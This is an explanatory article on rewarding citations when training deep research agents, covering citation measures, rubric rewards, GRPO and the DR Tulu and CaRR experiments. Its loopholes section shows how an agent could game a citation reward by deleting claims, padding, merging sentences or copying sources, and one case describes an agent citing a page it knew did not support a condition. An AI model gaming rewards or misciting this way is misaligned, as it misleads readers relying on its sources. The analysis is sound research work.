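# Rewarding citations when training deep research agents, and whether it makes their answers more reliable

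## Deep research agents, citations and rewards: the background

A deep research agent is a language model that searches the web over many steps, reads what it finds, and writes a long answer with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity sell such agents, and academic groups have released open ones. The citations let a reader check the answer without redoing the research, but only if the cited pages support the sentences that cite them, which they often do not.

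Since late 2025, several groups have tried to improve deep research agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Part of the score depends on whether the sources support the text. But a source can support a false claim, and a report of true, supported claims can still omit what the reader needed. Whether an experiment shows that this training makes answers more reliable therefore depends on whether it measured support, truth or completeness.

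### One question, from search to citation

To answer a question such as whether a low-emission zone improved children's health in the invented town of Marrowby, agents commonly work in a loop of thought, action and observation. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe a version with three tools. The search tool takes a query and returns a list of pages, each with its title, address and a snippet of text. The open tool fetches one page and returns its first 10,000 characters. The find tool looks for a keyword in that page and returns the text around each match.

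The agent might search for air quality in Marrowby, open a council report from the results, and then look for the word "asthma" in it. Each observation is added to the text the model uses to generate its next step. If the report's figures stop in 2021, the agent can search for later ones. Eventually it writes its answer, with links to the pages it used. The complete attempt, from the first thought to the final answer, is one rollout.

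Agents differ in how precisely they cite. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) presents an open 8-billion-parameter agent that attaches individual snippets to its claims, whereas commercial agents typically link to whole pages. Readers can check a snippet in seconds, but they may have to search a long page for the relevant paragraph. If the agent opened only the top of the page, it may never have retrieved that paragraph.

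### Four ways a citation can fail

Suppose the finished report contains this sentence and cites one link for it: "After Marrowby opened its low-emission zone in 2019, roadside nitrogen dioxide fell by 30 percent and hospital admissions of children with asthma fell by 12 percent."

The source may not exist, because the model generated a plausible address for a report that nobody wrote. It may exist but be irrelevant, like a page about parking permits inside the zone. It may support only part of the claim, like a monitoring report that gives the nitrogen dioxide figure but doesn't mention hospitals. Or it may support the whole claim, but the claim may still be false. For example, a council press release might give both figures, but the admissions figure could be wrong because an official forgot to count one of the town's two hospitals, when admissions had not actually changed.

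A reader who follows the link will notice the missing page immediately and the parking page soon after. Noticing partial support requires comparing the source closely with the sentence. Even a close reading of the press release won't reveal that its figure is false, because the evidence against it is in other sources.

Two measures cover part of this ground. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, defined them for ALCE, a benchmark in which systems answer questions from a fixed collection of passages:

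- Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. A statement without a citation scores zero, and so does one with partial support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that pass a relevance test. A citation fails if it does not support the statement alone and the other citations support it just as well without it. It also fails whenever the statement as a whole lacks full support.

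By these definitions, the monitoring report scores zero on both measures, although half the sentence depends on it. The faulty press release gets full marks on both, because the test compares the sentence only with the passage. Other researchers define the two measures differently, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

### Outcome rewards and rubric rewards

The simplest training score is an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches a known correct answer and 0 otherwise. Developers of search agents usually build questions for this purpose from a graph of linked facts, obscuring the names so that the agent has to uncover one fact after another. The final answer is a short name that a program or a judge model can check easily.

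The score doesn't measure how the agent reached its answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent can ignore half the conditions in a question, or guess, and get the same reward as one that verified everything. A survey of rubric methods, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), treats this as a reason to add finer scores to outcome rewards even where a correct answer exists.

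There is usually no single correct answer to check a report against. Two good reports on Marrowby could differ in length, order and emphasis, and even in their conclusions. Shao and colleagues add that nobody can list in advance everything a good answer to an open question should contain, and that judging an answer often takes recent information the judge model does not have.

Rubric rewards replace the single check with a list of them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, wrote the score as a weighted share:

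$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. If the only criterion is that the answer matches the known one, the formula reduces to an outcome reward. In their experiments, a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, and there was a further category for pitfalls to avoid. Shao and colleagues use a similar formula, in which the judge can also award half marks and undesirable behaviour can carry a negative weight.

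A rubric for the Marrowby question might have four criteria: whether the report gives the change in nitrogen dioxide (essential), presents evidence on children's illness (essential), discusses other possible causes of any change (important), and gives the zone's opening date (optional). The weights add up to 3.0. None of the criteria concerns citations, so a report with invented figures could score well if the judge didn't notice them. To reward claims for being supported by their sources, developers must write this into the criteria or add a separate citation reward, a score for how well the cited passages support the claims.

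Gunjal and colleagues tested rubric rewards on a model that answered medical and science questions without searching or citing. One comparison, on 1,000 held-out medical conversations, helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of expert knowledge. The model scored 23.9 percent when trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating. The score rose to 31.7 percent when the judge also saw a reference answer, to 32.0 percent when it used a rubric written without reference answers, and to 35.9 percent when it used a rubric written from them. The rubric and the expert knowledge in the reference answers each added about eight points alone, and twelve together. The best results came from a variant in which the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one overall rating, so the experiment is stronger evidence for explicit criteria than for a weighted sum of scores on each criterion.

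### How GRPO turns scores into training

A reward becomes useful only once it changes the model. Both Zhang and colleagues and Shao and colleagues rely on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning. It samples a group of rollouts for the same question, scores each one, and compares each score with the group's average. The result is the advantage. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, gives it for a group of $M$ rollouts as:

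$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(R_j-\mu)^2}$$

$R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the Marrowby question and the judge scores each one with the rubric above.

| Rollout | Criteria met | Reward | Distance from mean | Advantage |
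|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both essential, and the important one | 2.7 / 3.0 = 0.90 | +0.40 | +1.31 |
| B | Both essential | 2.0 / 3.0 = 0.67 | +0.17 | +0.54 |
| C | One essential | 1.0 / 3.0 = 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.54 |
| D | The optional one only | 0.3 / 3.0 = 0.10 | −0.40 | −1.31 |

The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation about 0.31. Training raises the probability of the tokens (the word fragments a model generates) in A and B, and lowers it for those in C and D. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change these probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also exclude the text of retrieved web pages from the update, so the agent learns only from tokens it generated.

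Because training compares each score with the others in its group, the model learns nothing when all four scores are equal. This often happens with outcome rewards on hard questions, where all four attempts may be wrong and score zero. Rubric scores are more likely to differ, and the model can learn from the differences.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn small differences in reward into large differences in advantage. If the four rewards were 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48, the advantages would be +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, nearly the same as in the table, although the answers are almost equally good. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same bias for groups in which nearly every answer is right or nearly every answer is wrong. If the rewards come from a judge model whose scores shift by a few hundredths from one reading to the next,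 this noise may push the model strongly in an arbitrary direction.

Standard GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If rollout A contains nine sound sources and one invented one, training reinforces the invented source along with the rest. A reward for citations can lower A's total, but it does not single out the sentence at fault unless the method assigns credit to individual sentences.

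### History, 2021 to 2025

Researchers were training models to support their answers with evidence before deep research agents existed. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to use a text-only browser, with commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote. Human labelers compared pairs of answers, and the quotes let them judge each answer without doing their own research. They preferred the best model's answers to those of human demonstrators 56 percent of the time, but Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure encouraged the model to pick references that labelers would find convincing, whether or not these gave a fair picture. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built GopherCite, which had to back each answer with a verbatim quote. They trained a reward model, a network that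 predicts human judgements, on about 33,000 rated pairs of answers. Human raters found the best versions' answers both plausible and supported for 80 percent of factual questions and 67 percent of explanatory ones, on sets of little more than a hundred questions each. Reinforcement learning raised that share for the model's first answer from 50 to 61 percent on factual questions and from 36 to 46 percent on explanatory ones, with a margin of error of seven to eight points on each figure. GopherCite's answers could also be supported but false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as supported.

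Human ratings are slow and expensive, so the ALCE benchmark of 2023 replaced them with a classifier that decides whether one text follows from another. On its explanatory questions, about half the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used ALCE's measures as rewards, with separate points for key facts, supported sentences and relevant citations. On the explanatory questions, the citation recall of its 7-billion-parameter model rose from 50 to 61 percent and precision from 46 to 60 percent, while coverage of key facts fell from 12.0 to 11.5 percent. Most of the gain in recall came from fine-tuning on the best-scoring of several candidate answers; reinforcement learning alone reached only 51 percent. Because the tests used the same measures as the training, the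 gains show that the model learned what it was scored on, but they are weaker evidence that readers would find the citations better. Huang and colleagues also inspected 30 answers by hand and found that the model had misread its sources in 63 percent of the citation errors. *Rubrics as Rewards* appeared in 2025, and later work on deep research agents combined its checklists with citation scores like these.

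### The benchmarks

BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are short but hard to find on the web. An agent's score is the share it answers correctly. Citations don't affect the score, so a higher score is evidence of better searching and reasoning, but only indirect evidence about the agent's use of sources.

DeepResearch Bench requires full reports on questions from many fields. It scores report quality and citation accuracy separately, so a higher score for quality does not show whether citation accuracy also improved. Papers do not always give both scores.

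ScholarQA-CS2 contains questions that require synthesizing scientific literature. Its overall score combines a rubric score for content with citation precision and citation recall. Shao and colleagues note that the earlier open agents in their comparison produced no citations, so they scored zero on the citation measures. Much of a large lead over such agents in the overall score can therefore come from simply including citations. The separate precision and recall figures are a better measure of whether those citations support the claims.

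## How a citation score is computed, and what the formula pays for

Shao and colleagues published the complete formula of the citation reward they used to train DR Tulu. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) adapted it for another 8-billion-parameter agent and published their instructions to the judge model. Readers can use the formula and the instructions to work out, without looking at any training runs, which changes to an answer would raise its score.

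### From answer to score

The calculation uses the question, the answer and the passages the agent retrieved, each stored with an identifier. The first step divides the answer into claims and records which identifiers each claim cites. DR Tulu wraps each cited claim in a citation tag, and Zhu and colleagues use these tags to divide the answer, treating the text inside a tag as a cited claim and the text outside as uncited claims.

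Each claim then gets a recall score, $r$. If the claim has citations, the judge model reads all the cited passages joined together and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. If the claim has no citation, it scores 0 when the judge decides it needed one and 1 otherwise.

The precision score, $p$, is 1 if the joined passages are relevant to the claim and 0 otherwise. A claim without citations gets 1 because it has no irrelevant citations. Both measures are more lenient than the measures of the same name in ALCE, where partial support scored zero and each citation was tested separately.

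The two scores are combined as a harmonic mean, known as F1, which is low if either score is low:

$$F_1(c) = \frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c)+p(c)}$$

If both scores are 0, so is F1. The reward averages F1 over all the claims $C$ in the answer and adds a second term, $v$, the share of distinct cited identifiers that belong to a passage in the store:

$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6 \cdot \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} F_1(c) + 0.4 \cdot v$$

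An answer that cites nothing has a $v$ of 0. The first term is meant to catch irrelevant sources and partial support. The second term penalizes invented sources, the first of the four failures described earlier.

Precision has almost no effect on the score. A passage that supports a claim, even partly, must be relevant to it, so a consistent judge will never give a precision of 0 to a claim with a recall above 0. Each claim can therefore score only 1, 0.67 or 0, and the only effect of precision is to raise the score for partial support from 0.5 to 0.67.

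### A worked example

Suppose an agent's answer about Marrowby contains five claims, and every identifier in it is real.

| Claim | Citation | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside nitrogen dioxide fell by 30 percent. | Monitoring report with this figure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The zone opened in 2019 and covers the whole town centre. | Council page with the date only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
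| Hospital admissions of children with asthma fell by 12 percent. | Page about parking permits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic on the ring road rose by a fifth. | None, but it needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other changes in the town may also have played a part, as discussed next. | None, and it needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average F1 is 0.53. Multiplied by 0.6, this gives 0.32, and the valid identifiers add 0.40, for a reward of 0.72.

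The agent could raise this score by finding a hospital report for the asthma figure and a traffic count for the ring road, or by deleting both claims. If it deletes them, the average over the remaining three is 0.89 and the reward rises to 0.93, although the answer no longer covers children's health, which was the question.

### Loopholes visible on paper

Other edits change the score without improving the evidence:

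| Change to the original answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| Join the ring-road claim to the nitrogen dioxide claim in one sentence, citing the monitoring report | 0.75 |
| Add five sentences that need no source | 0.86 |
| Delete the asthma and ring-road claims | 0.93 |
| Keep only the nitrogen dioxide claim | 1.00 |
| Keep only the sentence that needs no source | 0.60 |
| Cite a real but irrelevant passage for all five claims | 0.40 |

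Leaving claims out can raise the reward because the reward is an average. A new claim raises it only if the claim scores above the current average. Adding a partly supported claim would raise the original answer's average of 0.53 but lower the average of 0.89 reached after the deletions. The better supported an answer already is, the more confident the agent needs to be in another claim before including it, and an answer with a single well-supported sentence gets the maximum score.

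The formula also weights all claims equally, so the date the zone opened counts as much as the change in asthma admissions. If the first step treats a sentence announcing the next topic as a claim, as it does in the version by Zhu and colleagues, that sentence counts just as much, which is why padding raises the score.

Joining a supported claim and an unsupported one in a single sentence can raise the citation score. The two claims average 0.5 as separate sentences, but the joined sentence gets 0.67, the score for partial support, if the judge treats support for one of two claims as partial. This leaves the reader worse off, because the citation now appears to cover both claims.

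Extra citations don't lower the score as long as their identifiers are real. The judge reads all the passages cited for a claim together, so a claim with one good source and nine irrelevant ones scores 1, the same as with the good source alone. The nine would fail ALCE's relevance test.

The agent can also easily avoid inventing sources, because the valid identifiers are in its context and it only has to copy one. An answer with one valid identifier anywhere in it and no invented ones gets the full 0.4, whatever the cited passage contains. In DR Tulu's training, a separate formatting reward also gives 0.3 of its 1 point to any answer with at least one citation.

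Zhu and colleagues' instructions to the judge describe full support as a case where the passage supports "most information in the statement" and the two texts are "almost identical". The word "most" could allow a sentence with one unsupported detail to get full marks. A sentence that accurately combines three studies may not meet the standard, although combining studies is much of the purpose of a research report. Copying the passage is the safest way to meet it. Shao and colleagues give verbatim copying as an example of reward hacking that rubric criteria with negative weights can suppress.

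Their instructions for uncited claims exempt introductions, transitions and summaries of claims already cited. "Overall, the zone has made Marrowby's children healthier" might be the most important sentence in the report, but it scores 1 without any evidence if the judge classifies it as a summary.

This reward, like ALCE's measures, gives full marks to a false claim if its source contains the same error. A true figure scores 0 if the agent cites the wrong page for it. If the agent finds two studies that disagree and cites only one, its score doesn't drop, because the formula doesn't account for evidence the answer leaves out.

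### What the other rewards change

Developers combine the citation reward with other rewards during training. Zhu and colleagues give it a weight of 0.2, alongside 0.5 for the rubric, 0.2 for formatting and 0.1 for making enough searches. In the Marrowby rubric described earlier, evidence on children's illness carries a third of the total weight. Deleting only the asthma claim would raise the citation reward from 0.72 to 0.80, which would add 0.016 to the combined reward. But if the rubric judge had given the claim full credit, deleting it would also subtract 0.167 from the combined reward, about ten times as much as it added.

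So the rubric discourages deleting useful claims, but it can also discourage deleting unsupported ones. With these weights, an agent that can't find a source for the asthma figure scores higher if it keeps the figure with an irrelevant citation than if it leaves it out. Zhu and colleagues reduce this risk by showing the rubric judge the evidence behind each factual criterion, so a wrong figure should lose credit there. No criterion mentions the ring road, so deleting that claim loses no rubric credit and gains 0.016.

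They also made the 0.4 term harder to earn. Their version multiplies the share of valid identifiers by the share of cited claims that are long enough to be meaningful (at least 18 characters and four words or similar units). This product contributes up to 70 percent of the term, spreading citations evenly adds up to 10 percent, and citing six or more distinct sources adds 20 percent. One valid but useless citation now scores about 0.3 instead of 0.4, but six of them, evenly spaced, still score almost the full 0.4. The additions also favour six scattered sources over two in the same paragraph, even when the question needs only two.

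### Sentence, snippet or page

The scores also depend on how much text a single citation covers. DR Tulu mostly cites snippets, but its browsing tool returns the text of a page under one identifier, so a citation to that result covers far more. When commercial agents gave only links, Shao and colleagues scored them on ScholarQA-CS2 by fetching the linked pages and looking for support anywhere in them.

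Citing more text makes a citation more likely to contain the support for a claim, and almost certain to contain something relevant, but also harder to check. A short excerpt can lose its meaning without the text around it. For example, "They fell by 12 percent" supports the asthma claim only if the citation also includes the sentence before it, about hospital admissions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*. They used 585 questions about long documents from the LongBench-Cite benchmark and divided each document into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. Four open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters read the whole document, answered the question and cited chunks by number. A judge model then scored each statement. Recall used the same three levels as DR Tulu's reward, applied to all the cited chunks together, but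 precision was the share of cited chunks that contained relevant information.

Larger chunks mean more cited text, so the researchers sorted statements into bands by the total number of sentences cited and compared chunk sizes only within the same band. In all 16 combinations of model and band, the finest chunks available did worse than some coarser size. The best size was four to eight sentences in 12 of them. The best size raised F1 by 2 to 97 percent over the finest chunks, with a median of 40 percent. When Llama-3.3-70B cited 8 to 15 sentences, its F1 was 0.37 with single-sentence chunks and 0.67 with eight-sentence chunks.

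The best chunk size depended on the task. For statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, the same model did best with four-sentence chunks on questions that required linking separate facts, and with 16-sentence chunks on summaries of government reports. Moving from single sentences to the best size for citations hardly changed the correctness of the answers. Pooled over all bands, the change ranged from −2.3 to +4.4 percent, depending on the model.

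Chunk size changed the ranking of the models. For statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, the 120-billion-parameter model ranked last of the four with two-sentence chunks and first with 16-sentence chunks. Two papers that score citations with different units may therefore rank the same systems differently, even if both scores are called F1.

Part of the gain probably comes from how the study measured precision. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences that together fully support a statement, but only one of them contains relevant information by itself. Cited as one chunk, they have a precision and an F1 of 1, while the same sentences cited separately have a precision of 0.125 and an F1 of 0.22. Wang and colleagues reply that this effect doesn't change recall, which still peaked below the largest chunk size in 15 of the 16 combinations. That is good evidence that very large chunks make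 support worse, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement from one sentence to eight comes from better evidence rather than more lenient counting.

Another difficulty is that the statements were sorted afterwards, so each band contains different statements at each chunk size. Llama-3.3-70B cited 8 to 15 sentences for 339 statements when citing single sentences, and for 1,077 when citing eight-sentence chunks. A statement for which a model cites nine scattered sentences may be harder to support. The main comparison also leaves out statements that cite only one sentence, where fine citations should work best. In a further test that did not use the bands, the researchers chose the best chunk size for each type of task on half of the questions and applied it to the other half, where F1 was 16 to 30 percent higher than with single sentences. This makes it less likely that the sorting alone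 produced the result, but the test used the same measure of precision.

For DR Tulu's reward, the recall results matter more than the F1 results because its judge assesses relevance on the joined passages, so dividing the same text into smaller citations would not lower precision. The study also gave its models the complete document and did not train them on the scores. The findings are a reason to try paragraph-sized snippets instead of single sentences, but they don't show what an agent would learn from a reward based on either.

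The study also didn't measure how easily people can check the citations, though ease of checking is the usual argument for short ones. But its results cast doubt on the assumption that short citations are always convenient. When models cited 8 to 15 single sentences for a statement (about nine on average), the judge considered only 30 to 39 percent of them relevant. The researchers checked 200 statements by hand. Their impression was that they often had to read beyond the citation when chunks were one or two sentences long, and that most of the work was finding the relevant part when chunks had 16 or more sentences.

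### From incentives to behaviour

A scoring formula shows which behaviours would raise an agent's score, whatever model the agent uses, provided that the judge follows its instructions. The formula alone does not establish whether training will lead an agent to those behaviours.

GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the rollouts, and Shao and colleagues sampled eight for each question. An answer in which no sentence needs a source would get a citation score of 0.6, but it would score close to zero on the rubric, and a model fine-tuned on cited reports is unlikely to produce one. The agent is more likely to raise its citation score by leaving out doubtful claims. Rollouts for the same question already differ in how many claims they make, so training can favour the more cautious ones.

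The citation reward also cannot reinforce a behaviour that all eight rollouts share. Once the agent always cites valid identifiers, the 0.4 term is the same for every rollout and stops affecting training, unless the agent starts inventing identifiers again. But if the rollouts tie on the rubric and the other rewards, the citation reward determines which of them training reinforces, however small its weight.

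A judge that makes mistakes can also reward behaviour the formula was meant to penalize. The formula can't show how much a citation reward adds to what the agent already learns from the rubric, so Shao and colleagues tested switching the citation reward off partway through training.

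## Training experiments on questions with a known answer

A citation reward is easier to test on questions with a short, known answer than on long reports. Researchers can train two copies of a model on the same questions, rewarding one for correct answers alone and the other for correct answers with supporting sources, then count how often each is right. Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison with a method they named Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) and presented the work at the ACL conference in July 2026.

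### How CaRR scores an answer

CaRR takes its criteria from the question. Before training begins, a language model splits each question into statements of one fact each, with placeholders for the names the agent has to find, and these statements then stay fixed.

One example question is "A chemist came from a town that opened a low-emission zone in 2019. She studied at a university that a wool merchant founded, and later set up a museum. What is the museum's name?" It splits into five statements, in which E0 stands for the final answer. The other columns of the table show how one imagined answer does on each statement.

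| Statement | Does the answer give the names? | Do the cited pages support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. E1 is a town that opened a low-emission zone in 2019. | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The chemist E2 came from E1. | Yes | Yes |
| 3. E2 studied at the university E3. | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The wool merchant E4 founded E3. | No | Not checked |
| 5. E2 set up the museum E0. | Yes | No |

A judge model first reads the final answer and extracts the name it gives for each placeholder. The answer above never names the merchant, so statement 4 gets no credit. The names must be explicit, but they don't have to match the ones used to build the question.

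A program then extracts up to 20 web addresses from the final answer. The limit prevents the agent from gaining credit by citing everything it saw. The program gathers the text the agent retrieved from those pages, including search snippets and keyword matches. The judge reads all this text together and decides whether it fully supports each remaining statement, with the names filled in. Partial support earns no credit. In the example, the pages support statements 1 to 3, but no page mentions who set up the museum.

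The last check keeps only the statements that a chain of supported statements links to the final answer. Two statements are linked if they share a name. Only statement 5 mentions the museum, and it has no support, so none of the three supported statements is linked to the answer and the score falls from 3/5 to 0. If the agent had also cited a page about the museum's founder, statement 5 would have support and would link the museum to the chemist, and through her to the university and the town, for a score of 4/5.

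The agent loses less credit when the unsupported statement is further from the answer. If the pages supported statement 5 but not statement 2, the agent would keep credit for statements 3 and 5 and lose it only for statement 1, which would no longer connect to anything. Without this check, an agent could earn credit by naming any town that opened a low-emission zone in 2019, and there may be many.

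CaRR measures how many of the question's conditions the cited pages support. Because these conditions come from the question, the agent can't raise its score by deleting doubtful claims or padding the answer, as it could with DR Tulu's citation reward. Citing an invented address doesn't help either, since the agent retrieved no text from it. But CaRR doesn't check whether each sentence has a sound citation. The judge reads the cited pages as one pool, so a citation attached to the wrong sentence can earn the same credit as one attached to the right sentence. CaRR also doesn't check claims that go beyond the question's conditions, such as an added statement that the chemist won a prize.

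### Combining support with correctness

Zhang and colleagues add the CaRR score to an outcome reward and train with GRPO, a combination they call C-GRPO. The reward for rollout $i$ is:

$$R_i = (1-\alpha)\,O_i + \alpha\,O_i\,\frac{S_i}{\max_j S_j}$$

Here $O_i$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, $S_i$ is the CaRR score, $\max_j S_j$ is the best CaRR score in the group, and the weight $\alpha$ is 0.3. If the best score in a group is 4/5, a correct rollout with a score of 3/5 has 0.75 of the best score and gets a reward of 0.925. A correct rollout with a CaRR score of 0 gets 0.7. A rollout gets 0 if its answer is wrong, however good its citations are, or if it breaks the required format or runs out of space.

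How strongly this reward favours support depends on how many rollouts are correct. When all eight rollouts in a group are correct, their rewards differ only because of their CaRR scores. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight of 0.3, so the update depends only on support. If six rollouts earn 1, one correct but unsupported rollout earns 0.7 and one wrong rollout earns 0, the average is 0.84, so training makes the unsupported rollout less likely even though its answer is correct.

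But if only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65 whether its reward is 0.7 or 1, because the other seven all get a reward of 0. C-GRPO therefore reinforces a lucky guess on a hard question as strongly as an outcome reward would, and it pushes the agent to find support mainly on questions it can already answer fairly often.

### Accuracy with and without the citation score

The experiments used two open Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Both first learned the format from 832 successful rollouts by a larger model, GLM-4.6. They then trained with reinforcement learning on 2,234 questions from DeepDive, a dataset built from a graph of linked facts. Rollouts in this stage were limited to 64,000 tokens.

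Zhang and colleagues compared C-GRPO with GRPO using the outcome reward alone, and with E-GRPO, a method that gives a wrong answer some credit if the agent came across the right names on the way. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*, had introduced E-GRPO a few months earlier. The tests were BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, and two other sets of questions that require searching, xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA. Each agent took them once with the 64,000-token limit it had trained under and once with twice as much space. These are the averages over the four tests, in percent correct:

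| Model and token limit | Fine-tuned only | GRPO | E-GRPO | C-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, 64,000 | 22.8 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 32.8 |
| 4B, 128,000 | 30.3 | 28.7 | 30.5 | 36.6 |
| 30B, 64,000 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 33.7 | 38.2 |
| 30B, 128,000 | 37.6 | 37.0 | 38.4 | 43.0 |

Before rounding, C-GRPO led GRPO by 5.1 points for the smaller model at 64,000 tokens and by 8.0 at 128,000. For the larger model, the leads were 2.6 and 6.0 points. C-GRPO also scored higher than GRPO on every individual test.

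With the longer limit, outcome-only training (GRPO) left both models slightly worse than fine-tuning alone. C-GRPO was still 5 to 6 points better than fine-tuning, so most of its lead over GRPO at that limit comes from its own improvement rather than GRPO's decline. But the comparison covers only one trained model per method and size, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

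In *EG-GRPO*, another group (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reran C-GRPO as a baseline for their own method, training similar Qwen3 models on a different set of 2,316 questions. Across BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA and the May 2025 edition of xbench-DeepSearch, C-GRPO beat GRPO by an average of 2.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.9 for the 30-billion-parameter one. On BrowseComp, the gains were only 0.3 and 0.1 points. On the October 2025 edition of xbench-DeepSearch, C-GRPO did worse than GRPO, by 2.0 and 2.5 points. Researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method, which may explain part of the difference from the original results. Still, the rerun makes a gain of a few points on most tests more believable than a gain of eight.

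### Longer searches and fewer shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to a change in how the agents search. Early in training, both the GRPO and C-GRPO agents made fewer tool calls, which kept them from running out of space. The GRPO agents' calls then rose a little and fell again. The C-GRPO agents' calls kept rising, and their rate of correct answers in training stayed slightly above the GRPO agents' rate.

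The GRPO and C-GRPO agents handled one training question differently. The question starts with a charity that raises money for three health organizations, gives clues about a hospital, a city with stone buildings and a bus station, and ends by asking which body took over a scenic road beside an international river in the early 1970s. The GRPO agent recognized the road from the last few clues and answered correctly after 21 rounds, citing two Wikipedia pages. It guessed in its reasoning that the city might be Ottawa but didn't check. The C-GRPO agent worked for 41 rounds, identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, and cited a page for every condition.

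The two answers are equally correct for someone who only wanted the name of the body. Checking the other conditions matters more when several candidates fit the last clue, or when the agent can't find one at all. One BrowseComp question asked for the nationality of a journalist whom one of a married pair of spies had helped research a novel. The GRPO agent hadn't identified the spies after 37 rounds. It settled on an American columnist who writes spy novels, cited his Wikipedia page, and answered American. The C-GRPO agent found the couple in 54 rounds and correctly answered Australian.

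The successful answer also has flaws. One condition in the question was that a spy accidentally revealed himself to a group of foreign officers in Asia. The C-GRPO agent noted in its reasoning that its source described a former acquaintance instead, but it still cited the page for that condition. It also listed Shanghai among the places where the spy worked in the Americas. Zhang and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate careful verification, so the cases can't show how common such verification is. They do show that an agent can find the right answer and give a citation for every step even when it hasn't confirmed them all.

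### How much of the answer the sources support

Zhang and colleagues applied CaRR's checks to the 30-billion-parameter agents to find out whether fewer claims went unsupported. They used only BrowseComp questions that all the agents had answered correctly within 64,000 tokens. The first five rows below give their averages per question, and the last row is calculated from those averages.

| Measure | Fine-tuned only | GRPO | C-GRPO |
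|---|---|---|---|
| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Statements in the question | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Statements with all names given | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Named statements that the cited pages support | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Supported statements linked to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Share of named statements without support | 22.5% | 29.3% | 19.5% |

Outcome-only training made the agent's answers less well supported. The GRPO agent named fewer of the things the question described, and its sources backed a smaller share of its statements about them. Because the comparison included only correct answers, this is the study's best evidence that rewarding correctness alone teaches an agent to neglect its sources.

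The C-GRPO agent's unsupported share was about ten points lower than the GRPO agent's but only three points lower than the fine-tuned agent's. Rounding in the published averages could account for more than two of those three points. On this measure, C-GRPO mostly avoided the damage done by outcome-only training. Even with C-GRPO, little more than half of the agent's statements on an average question had support and a link to the answer.

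The result is also limited because the comparison includes only questions that every agent solved. These are probably among the easier ones, and support may matter most where agents fail. A wrong answer can still have convincing citations, as the columnist's Wikipedia page did, and the comparison excludes all such cases.

The measure is also very close to the reward that C-GRPO was trained on, because it applies the same checks to the same kind of statements, taken from the question. An agent that learned to write answers the judge is likely to credit would also score higher on this measure, although the researchers found the judge mostly accurate in a small manual check. A stronger test would compare every sentence in the answer with its own citation, using a different judge or human readers.

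The experiment on long reports could have provided such a test. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents the questions from DeepResearch Bench, which differ greatly from the training questions. On the benchmark's 100-point quality scale, the larger model scored 42.0 after C-GRPO, 39.3 after GRPO and 37.5 after fine-tuning alone. The smaller model scored 37.5, 34.8 and 33.8, respectively. Reports improved in comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. However, the researchers did not report citation accuracy, which the benchmark measures separately. The result therefore shows that training on short answers can improve the quality of reports, but not whether their citations improved.

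### Which part of the reward raised accuracy

CaRR combines three checks, and an agent could become more accurate because of any of them. Zhang and colleagues retrained the smaller model without some of the parts and tested it with the 128,000-token limit:

| Version of the reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full C-GRPO | 36.6% |
| Without the check that the answer gives each name | 34.3% |
| Without the check for links to the answer | 31.9% |
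| CaRR credit for wrong answers as well as correct ones | 27.1% |
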